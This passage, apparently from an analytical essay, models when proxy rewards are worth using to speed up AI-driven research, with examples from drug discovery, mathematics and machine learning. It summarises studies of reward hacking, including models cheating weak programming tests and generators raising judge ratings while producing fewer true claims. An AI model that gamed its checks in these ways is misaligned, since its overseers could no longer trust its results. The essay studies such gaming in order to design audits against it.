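A simple model can show how much this matters. Suppose a final outcome takes 24 months to arrive, and one cycle of search guided by final outcomes improves a laboratory's methods by 1.0. A cycle guided by a proxy takes one month. It gains 0.3 if the proxy points the right way and loses 0.3 if it points the wrong way. Over 24 months, the proxy gains or loses $24 \times 0.3 = 7.2$. If $p$ is the chance that it points the wrong way, its average result is

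$$7.2\,(1-p) - 7.2\,p = 7.2\,(1 - 2p).$$

This is more than 1.0 as long as $p$ is below about 43%, so the fast search does better on average even with a proxy not much better than a coin toss. But a designer who uses a wrong proxy loses 7.2, when the slow search would have gained 1.0.

An audit reduces that loss. If it reveals the error after six cycles and the designer stops, the loss is only 1.8.

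| Search over 24 months | Proxy right | Proxy wrong | Average if $p$ = 30% | Beats final outcomes if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Proxy without an audit | 7.2 | −7.2 | 2.9 | 43% |
| Proxy with an audit after six cycles | 7.2 | −1.8 | 4.5 | 69% |

In the same model, misdirection makes a loss much more likely than noise does. If each cycle had an independent 30% chance of going the wrong way, the average result without an audit would still be 2.9, but the search would end with a loss only about 1% of the time. When one proxy governs all 24 cycles, the search has a 30% chance of ending with a loss of 7.2.

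The table's assumptions about the audit are optimistic. Final outcomes take 24 months, so results that arrive in month 6 must come from experiments that began 18 months before the search. The designer could audit the proxy on older ideas, which would reveal a proxy that was wrong from the start but not one that the generator later learned to exploit. Audits are also imperfect, and if the audit misses a fifth of wrong proxies and stops a tenth of good ones, the 69% falls to 59%.

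Several other assumptions affect the answer:

- **Gains and losses don't shrink.** If each proxy cycle changes the result by 10% less than the one before, 24 cycles add up to only 2.8, and the 43% falls to 32%.
- **A wrong proxy does as much harm as a right one does good.** If a bad proxy is merely useless, the fast search wins without an audit unless $p$ is above 86%.
- **The proxy never changes direction.** A proxy that is right for twelve cycles and wrong for the next twelve gains nothing overall, and an audit after six cycles would approve it. Hard optimisation can cause exactly this kind of reversal.
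- **Final outcomes are always right.** A replication can fail by bad luck, so the slow search would really gain somewhat less than 1.0.

The model is also based only on the average result, so a laboratory that would have to close after a loss of 7.2 should be more cautious than these percentages imply.

### Losses that nobody can undo

If a laboratory has kept the old version of its software, it can discard six months of misleading changes after a bad audit and return to where it began. The 1.8 then drops out of the calculation, leaving only the lost time, and the proxy is worth using unless $p$ is above 86%.

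At the other extreme, suppose a wrong proxy does an extra harm $H$ that nobody can undo, and does it before the audit reports. The audited search then beats final outcomes only if

$$p < \frac{6.2}{9 + H}.$$

With no extra harm, this gives the 69% in the table. The figure falls to 21% if $H$ is 20 and to about 6% if $H$ is 100. An earlier audit helps only if it comes before the harm. For example, the trial of the arrhythmia drugs ended their use for those patients, but only after some had died.

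Research that involves no patients can also have permanent losses. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If a problem was valuable mainly for the ideas people would have developed while working on it, a quick solution may permanently use up that value. Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a large AI-powered effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising directions.

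A designer who has kept the original generator can more easily restore lost diversity, but the experiments that went unproposed in the meantime will still have been delayed. Misleading results are harder to withdraw once other laboratories have built on them.

### How soon different fields get their answers

The 43% depends on how many proxy cycles fit into the wait for one final outcome. If $n$ cycles fit, and the gains per cycle stay the same, the break-even chance without an audit is

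$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{0.3\,n}\right).$$

| Proxy cycles per final outcome | Gain or loss from the proxy | Break-even chance of a wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | Never worth using |
| 6 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 12 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.2 | 43% |
| 60 | 18 | 47% |

A longer wait for the true outcome makes a proxy more attractive on average, but it also increases the damage if the proxy is wrong. A proxy that is as likely to be wrong as right gains nothing on average, however fast it is, so the break-even chance of being wrong is always below 50%.

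**Machine-learning experiments** are probably the easiest case for relying on early signals. Si, Yang and colleagues tested each pre-training idea in 25 minutes, while a full-scale test might take weeks or months. A search can therefore run many cycles before a full-scale result arrives, but these results still arrive soon enough for regular audits. Most mistakes waste only computing time, and a laboratory can go back to its old code. The main danger is that gains in small models disappear in large ones, which a few full-scale runs can reveal.

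**Laboratory biology** has a longer chain of proxies. A test on cells may take days, but its purpose is often to predict an effect in people years later. Scannell and Bosley note that researchers usually check each stage against the next one, such as a molecular test against an animal study, so a test can look successful without predicting the final outcome. Suppose molecular tests, cell tests, animal studies and human trials form a chain in which each stage has a correlation of 0.7 with the next and is related to later stages only through it. The molecular test then has a correlation of only $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$ with the human trial. Auditing each stage against the next alone would miss this loss of validity.

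**Clinical research** has the most to gain from speed, but its mistakes also do the most permanent harm. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, the summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, notes that a prevention trial could need decades of follow-up, so companies may never run one without a surrogate. It also suggests that regulators don't always match their caution to the evidence. A treatment's effect on the decline of eGFR, a measure of kidney function, predicts its effect on kidney failure very well across populations and treatments, but the FDA accepts this surrogate only in some settings. Progression-free survival is widely used despite its weak association with overall survival.

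In **mathematics**, a computer can check a formal proof as soon as someone has written it, so a generator can get a reliable reward for truth straight away. But 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 others, 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

The medallists' argument resembles the case against applying a surrogate to a new class of drugs. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, because people needed them to solve it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI systems can now produce the solution without that process, so a solved problem may indicate less new understanding than it used to. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false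 answers could damage the field.

The proxy can also undervalue useful work. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. A reward for solved problems would have given the attempt zero, even though Gowers learned a lot from it.

Not all mathematicians accept the medallists' view. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. On this view, AI companies are optimising a proxy that mathematicians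 already used.

Nguyen and the medallists disagree mainly about which final outcome matters. If the aim is to find out what is true, the proof checker measures that directly, so rewarding proofs that pass can't misdirect the search. If the aim is understanding, mathematics has one of the longest delays of any field, since some ideas, according to the medallists, take decades or centuries to become tools that everyone uses. A designer who wants understanding could check, for a sample of proofs, whether other mathematicians can explain the method and use it on a different problem. That would take much longer than checking the proofs, but far less than a century.

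### When to search, validate or wait

Validating a doubtful proxy first can be better than either using it immediately or waiting for every final outcome. In the model, a proxy with a 40% chance of being wrong gains 1.4 on average over 24 months without an audit. If the designer spends the first six months checking it against old results or looking for a better one, and this lowers the chance to 10%, the remaining 18 months gain 4.3 on average. If the chance was only 10% to begin with, starting immediately gains 5.8 on average, while even perfect validation would gain only 5.4 because of the lost months.

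Whether the speed of early signals is worth the risk depends on having old results to check them against, and on finishing that check in time. The Institute for Progress describes an effort to get the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. Researchers had measured bone density in trials for decades, so the effort needed no new experiments, but it still took from 2013 to December 2025.

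Searching straight away makes sense when final outcomes are slow, the proxy has already predicted the effects of similar ideas, and the laboratory can reverse its mistakes. The audit should then produce results before a wrong proxy can do much damage. For a new kind of idea, the laboratory should validate the proxy first, even if it works well elsewhere.

Waiting for final outcomes is better when they arrive almost as quickly as the proxy, since the proxy then saves little time. It is also better when a wrong choice could do serious, irreversible harm, unless the designer can limit the search to simulations or other work that cannot cause that harm. If the wait is so long that nobody would do the research, the designer can still use the proxy to choose which ideas to study, but require final outcomes before anyone applies the results to patients.

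## What would a reward with all the safeguards look like?

Drug discovery is a good field for seeing how the five safeguards fit together, because final outcomes are slow and mistakes are expensive. Owkin, a biotechnology company in Paris, has trained a research generator to propose cancer drug targets, which are usually proteins that a drug could act on. The description below is the company's own account, from *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*.

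### Owkin's reward

The generator receives a question about a cancer and writes a proposal that names a target gene and describes the mechanism, the patients and the planned experiments. A program then looks up the gene in reference tables and gives the proposal a reward of zero if the gene doesn't exist or the proposal doesn't fit the question. This check addresses a problem from early experiments, in which the generator proposed attacking "TREG3R", a gene that doesn't exist, and the proposal still got a high novelty score.

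Five model judges with web access score the proposals that pass:

- **Novelty:** does the idea differ from existing work?
- **Scientific rationale:** how strong are the biological argument and the genetic evidence?
- **Druggability:** could a drug reach the protein and act on it?
- **Clinical feasibility:** how quickly could a treatment get from the laboratory to approval?
- **Revenue potential:** how large is the market, and how many competitors are there?

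The reward combines the five scores. Owkin chose its judges by testing whether they gave the same idea the same score each time and whether they could distinguish good ideas from excellent ones. Scores for druggability and revenue were consistent, but those for novelty and clinical feasibility varied more. Consistent scores are not necessarily valid, since a judge that always preferred famous genes would also be consistent.

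Owkin first trained the generator without a KL penalty. After one pass through the training data, it proposed the same target, CXCR4, for every cancer. Owkin then restored the penalty, which kept the proposals varied.

The final training run took 60 steps and three hours on two GPUs. On questions held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.63, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5. But Owkin used this same reward for training, so the increase shows mainly that the generator learned to write proposals that the panel scores highly. Some of the increase may come just from passing the gene check more often. The account doesn't give the failure rate, but if a quarter of the original model's proposals failed the check and scored zero, the rest already averaged $0.47/0.75 \approx 0.63$.

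Owkin writes that its scientists could take the new targets into the laboratory, but it reports no laboratory result, patient-data analysis or clinical trial for any of them. It plans to test ideas against patient data next. In R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved*, Owkin's head of product, Jonas Béal, also describes feeding laboratory results back into the company's models and deliberately sampling ideas that fail. For this generator, however, Owkin has described only two of the five safeguards: a check for one off-pathway effect and a limit on optimisation pressure.

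### One formula for a safer reward

The rest of this example is an illustration with invented numbers, and Owkin has not built this system.

The designer first has to choose a final outcome. Benefit to patients would take more than a decade to observe, so suppose the designer settles for a test in mice, which is still a surrogate for that benefit. A target succeeds if, in two independent laboratories, blocking it slows tumour growth more than blocking the best existing target does.

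After each refit, at time $t$, the designer trains the generator to be

$$\mu_t = \arg\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\hat y_{k(x),t}\big(s(x)\big) - \sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi), \quad \text{with } p_t(x)\ge p_{\min}>0.$$

- $x$ is a proposal, $\pi$ is the original model and $\mu$ is any generator that training could produce.
- $s(x)$ is the panel's score for the proposal minus its score for the best existing target.
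- $k(x)$ is the hypothesis class, which a separate program assigns from the target's known biology.
- $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance of success in class $k$, fitted to all the audit results available at time $t$.
- $c_j(x)$ is the size of off-pathway effect $j$, and $w_j$ is the penalty per unit.
- $\lambda$ sets the limit on distance from the original model.
- $p_t(x)$ is the chance that the designer audits the proposal, which is never below $p_{\min}$.

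Revenue potential can't affect a tumour in a mouse, so the designer leaves it out of $s$ and uses it later to decide which successful targets to develop. The penalties could cover harm to healthy tissue and too many proposals for the same target. A gene that doesn't exist gets a penalty of 1. Owkin's reward of zero might not be low enough here, because a real target with large penalties could score below zero.

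### A year with 1,000 ideas

The generator writes 500 ideas in January and 500 in July. Each audit takes five months and costs $20,000, so the designer can refit the reward in July and again in December.

The ideas fall into two classes. Growth targets are proteins that tumour cells need to multiply, and immune targets affect how the immune system attacks the tumour. The original model writes 60% growth ideas and 40% immune ideas, and the panel gives a high score to a fifth of each. In past projects, 32% of high-scoring ideas and 12% of the others succeeded, but the records don't separate the classes. The first reward is therefore 0.32 for a high-scoring idea and 0.12 for any other. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose no idea incurs a penalty.

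With $\lambda = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of a high-scoring idea by $e^{0.2/0.2} \approx 2.7$, which raises the share of such ideas from 20% to about 40%. The designer randomly audits 30% of the high-scoring ideas and 20% of the others.

| January's ideas | Number | Audited | Successes | First reward | Reward from July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, high score | 120 | 36 | 12 (33%) | 0.32 | 0.33 |
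| Growth, other | 180 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Immune, high score | 80 | 24 | 3 (13%) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Immune, other | 120 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Overall, 25% of the audited high-scoring ideas succeeded, compared with 17% of the others, but this difference comes entirely from the growth class. Among immune targets, the success rate of high-scoring ideas was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the others, with a standard error of 11 points. A designer who ignored the classes would think the panel worked.

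That could be chance, so the designer combines each class's result with what past projects suggest about other classes. Suppose high-scoring ideas in those projects had an average advantage of 20 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between classes. The combined estimates are an advantage of 22 points for growth targets and a disadvantage of 5 points for immune targets. The immune estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the designer can't tell whether the panel's score helps or harms, and stops using it for immune targets. Every immune idea now earns the class's estimated success rate, which is $(3/0.3 + 6/0.2)/200 = 20\%$ after weighting by the audit probabilities.

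The designer trains again from the original model. July's 500 ideas include 123 high-scoring growth ideas, 163 other growth ideas and 214 immune ideas. Of the immune ideas, 43 have a high score, down from 80. The designer still runs 120 experiments but now audits only 10% of the ideas that the reward doesn't favour, which leaves 83 experiments for the high-scoring growth ideas. If the success rates stay the same, about 34 of the 120 experiments succeed.

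### What the safeguards cost

The 240 experiments cost $4.8 million. A company without the safeguards might use the first reward all year and spend the same amount testing only high-scoring ideas. In each half of the year, it would test 72 growth targets and 48 immune targets, and 30 of those 120 would succeed.

| Successes | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring ideas only | 30 | 30 | 60 |
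| With safeguards | 25 | 34 | 59 |

The safeguards find a real fault in the proxy, but in the first year they still lose more successes than they gain. If nothing else changed, the company using them would be ahead by the middle of the second year. If the panel had worked as well for immune targets as for growth targets, the company without safeguards would have had 80 successes and the company with them only 60. A quarter of the successes is a lot to lose for protection against a possible fault, but a designer with good records for each class of target could reduce the loss by auditing fewer low-scoring ideas.

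The delay is small because the generator trains and proposes ideas while the audits run. But the faulty reward stays in use for about six months. Waiting for the audits before any training would avoid that, but would add a delay of half a year.

### How the safeguards affect one another

Limiting optimisation pressure makes the audit more informative. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the first reward would have raised the share of high-scoring ideas to 93%. Only about 14 of the 200 immune ideas would then have had a lower score, and the designer would have audited about three of them, far too few to reveal the problem.

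A tight limit also keeps old audits useful for longer. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that reweighting a sample to represent a different distribution takes roughly $e^{D}$ observations, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two. By that rule, the designer can use 120 audits to evaluate a new generator if its divergence from the audited one is at most about $\log 120 \approx 4.8$. At a divergence of 7, the designer would need about 1,100 audits.

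Refitting would loosen the limit if the designer measured the KL penalty from the latest generator instead of the original model. Four rounds with the same reward would then have the same effect as one round at $\lambda/4$. In the example, that is 0.05, the setting at which the audit fails.

Fitting the reward to outcomes also limits the pressure towards high scores by itself, because a weak proxy produces predictions that are close together. From July, the rewards range from 0.11 to 0.33, so they can raise one idea's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most $e^{0.22/0.2} \approx 3$. For immune targets, the panel's score does not predict outcomes, so the reward creates no pressure towards high scores.

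Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a limit on distance can't stop a generator from exploiting a flaw that is already close to its normal behaviour. Random audits are good at finding these common flaws. If 10% of ideas had one, 120 random audits would include about twelve flawed ideas. For rare flaws, the designer still has to rely on the limit or on targeted audits.

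A penalty can make a reward look predictive even when the proxy it includes is useless. Suppose 50 of 100 ideas harm healthy tissue, and 10% of these succeed, compared with 30% of the rest. The panel's score doesn't predict success within either group. A large penalty for harm ranks every harmless idea above every harmful one, so the top half by total reward succeeds three times as often as the bottom half. Once the generator has learned to avoid harmful targets, only the useless score still affects how its ideas rank. The designer should therefore validate the panel's score among ideas that incur no penalty.

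A penalty can also count the same harm twice. If harm to healthy tissue makes mice fail the test, the fitted prediction already includes some of it, so the designer should save penalties for effects that the mouse test misses. The total of the penalties also needs a limit. *RLNVR* (2025), which trained a language model on noisy real-world rewards, describes several modest penalties that together outweighed the reward, after which the model just echoed text from its prompt. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60–75%, and the paper recommends keeping their total below half of a typical reward, which would be about 0.1 here. The penalty for a gene that doesn't exist is exempt from this limit because no idea based on such a gene is worth having.

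Audits and penalties can also depend on each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, 2026) trained models on programming problems with a simple test that the models could cheat and a thorough test that took too many resources to run every time. Each problem had a group of 16 attempts. The usual rescaling gave a cheating attempt a score of 3.75 if it was the only one to pass, compared with 0.97 if it was one of eight that passed, so the researchers first audited groups with few passes.

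This worked only with a large enough penalty. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. When all the passes in a group were cheats, lowering their rewards to 0.5 made every reward in the group equal, so the model learned nothing from it. Lowering them to −2.5 put cheats below ordinary failures, so training discouraged cheating. With the larger penalty, targeted audits reduced cheating from about a quarter of attempts to almost none. Random audits with the same penalty and budget rule left cheating at 36–56%.

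Li and colleagues also found a drawback of dividing by the audit probability. In a second task, it made the expected reward correct but gave each caught cheat a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. The extra noise harmed training, and accuracy on new problems ended 6–12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. In the drug-target example, the designer should therefore use the audit probabilities to refit the predictor, not to reward individual ideas. Results from a mouse experiment would arrive too late for this kind of targeting anyway, but those from a quick check of citations or genes would arrive in time.

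### Which failures remain

| Failure | Example | Safeguard that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy fails in one class | The panel misjudges immune targets | Validation by class |
| The proxy rejects good ideas | Low-scoring immune targets that work | Minimum audit probability |
| Nonsense earns a high score | A gene that doesn't exist | Penalty |
| A known side effect doesn't show in the proxy | A target that the heart also needs | Penalty |
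| Training makes a rare flaw common | An invented genetic association | Pressure limit, with targeted audits |
| The generator keeps repeating one idea | CXCR4 for every cancer | Penalty for crowding, helped by the pressure limit |
| The proxy gets worse as the generator changes | The generator learns phrases the panel likes | New audits and refitting |
| A target works in mice but not in patients | A tumour that depends on mouse biology | None until clinical results arrive |
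| Nobody measures a harm, and mice don't suffer it | A rare reaction in people | None |
| Nobody will run the experiment | A target with no suitable animal model | None |
| The original model almost never writes the good idea | A mechanism missing from the literature | None, and the pressure limit makes it worse |

### Published tests of several safeguards

No published study seems to have tested all five safeguards together on a research generator. The closest is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against ten requirements drawn from a real paper. The reward was the share of requirements the plan met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words.

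Goel and colleagues also graded the plans with a stronger model that played no part in the reward. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising but the stronger model's did not, so the researchers used the version from step 100. Experts then compared that version's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals and preferred the new plans 70% of the time. On feasibility, though, they chose the new plans only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study doesn't include an audit against final outcomes or a correction based on them.

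Its result on the KL penalty also differs from Owkin's. Plans from a smaller model met 29.7% of requirements without the penalty and 23.3% with it. The two results may differ because of the rewards. Goel and colleagues' requirements were specific to each goal, so a generator that wrote the same plan every time would have scored badly. Owkin's panel used the same five criteria for every cancer, which made it easier for one target to score well across all of them.

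Drug designers have combined more of the safeguards, but for molecules instead of hypotheses. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, trained a generator to design molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor. The training kept the generator close to its original version, and the reward favoured molecules that did not affect a heart channel linked to arrhythmia. After each round, a chemist checked 50 molecules, and the team refitted the predictor of binding. The team therefore used four of the five safeguards, though the audits relied on chemists' opinions and the refits came within days of training, not after late outcomes were known.

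Without feedback from chemists, the best molecules scored an average of 0.93 on the predictor but only 0.50 on a more reliable model used as a proxy for the truth. With feedback from three chemists, in separate runs, the score on the more reliable model was 0.55, 0.49 and 0.74. The first two chemists had misunderstood the question and judged whether they would prioritise a molecule as a drug candidate, so the team reworded it for the third. Even a well-chosen audit sample is therefore of little use if the people labelling it answer a different question.

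In another task, where the generator aimed for a particular solubility in fat, refitting the predictor every 250 training steps worked best. Refitting every 150 steps gave the generator too little time to adapt, and at intervals of 500 or more the predictor's errors grew. Nahal and colleagues also tried keeping the molecules similar to the predictor's training data. In this task, that gave the smallest errors but severely restricted the chemistry the generator could explore.

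Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, set a separate limit of that kind for each proxy. They used three predictors and gave a molecule no reward unless it was similar enough to the training data of all three. The required similarity was 0.66 for activity against a cancer protein but only 0.43 for the ability to cross membranes. A reward for drug targets could likewise set a separate limit for each of its five judges.

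Researchers could test all five safeguards on hypotheses without waiting for mouse experiments. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose claims about how the settings of small neural networks interact. Other researchers had already trained every network in the two sets they used, so Yang and Shi could look up whether each claim was true. They then had another model revise the generators' instructions and workflow to raise a model judge's ratings. The ratings rose for all three generators on both sets of networks, while the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. A designer could add the safeguards to this set-up one at a time, hide most of the answers to imitate a limited audit budget, and measure how much of the lost accuracy each safeguard restores.
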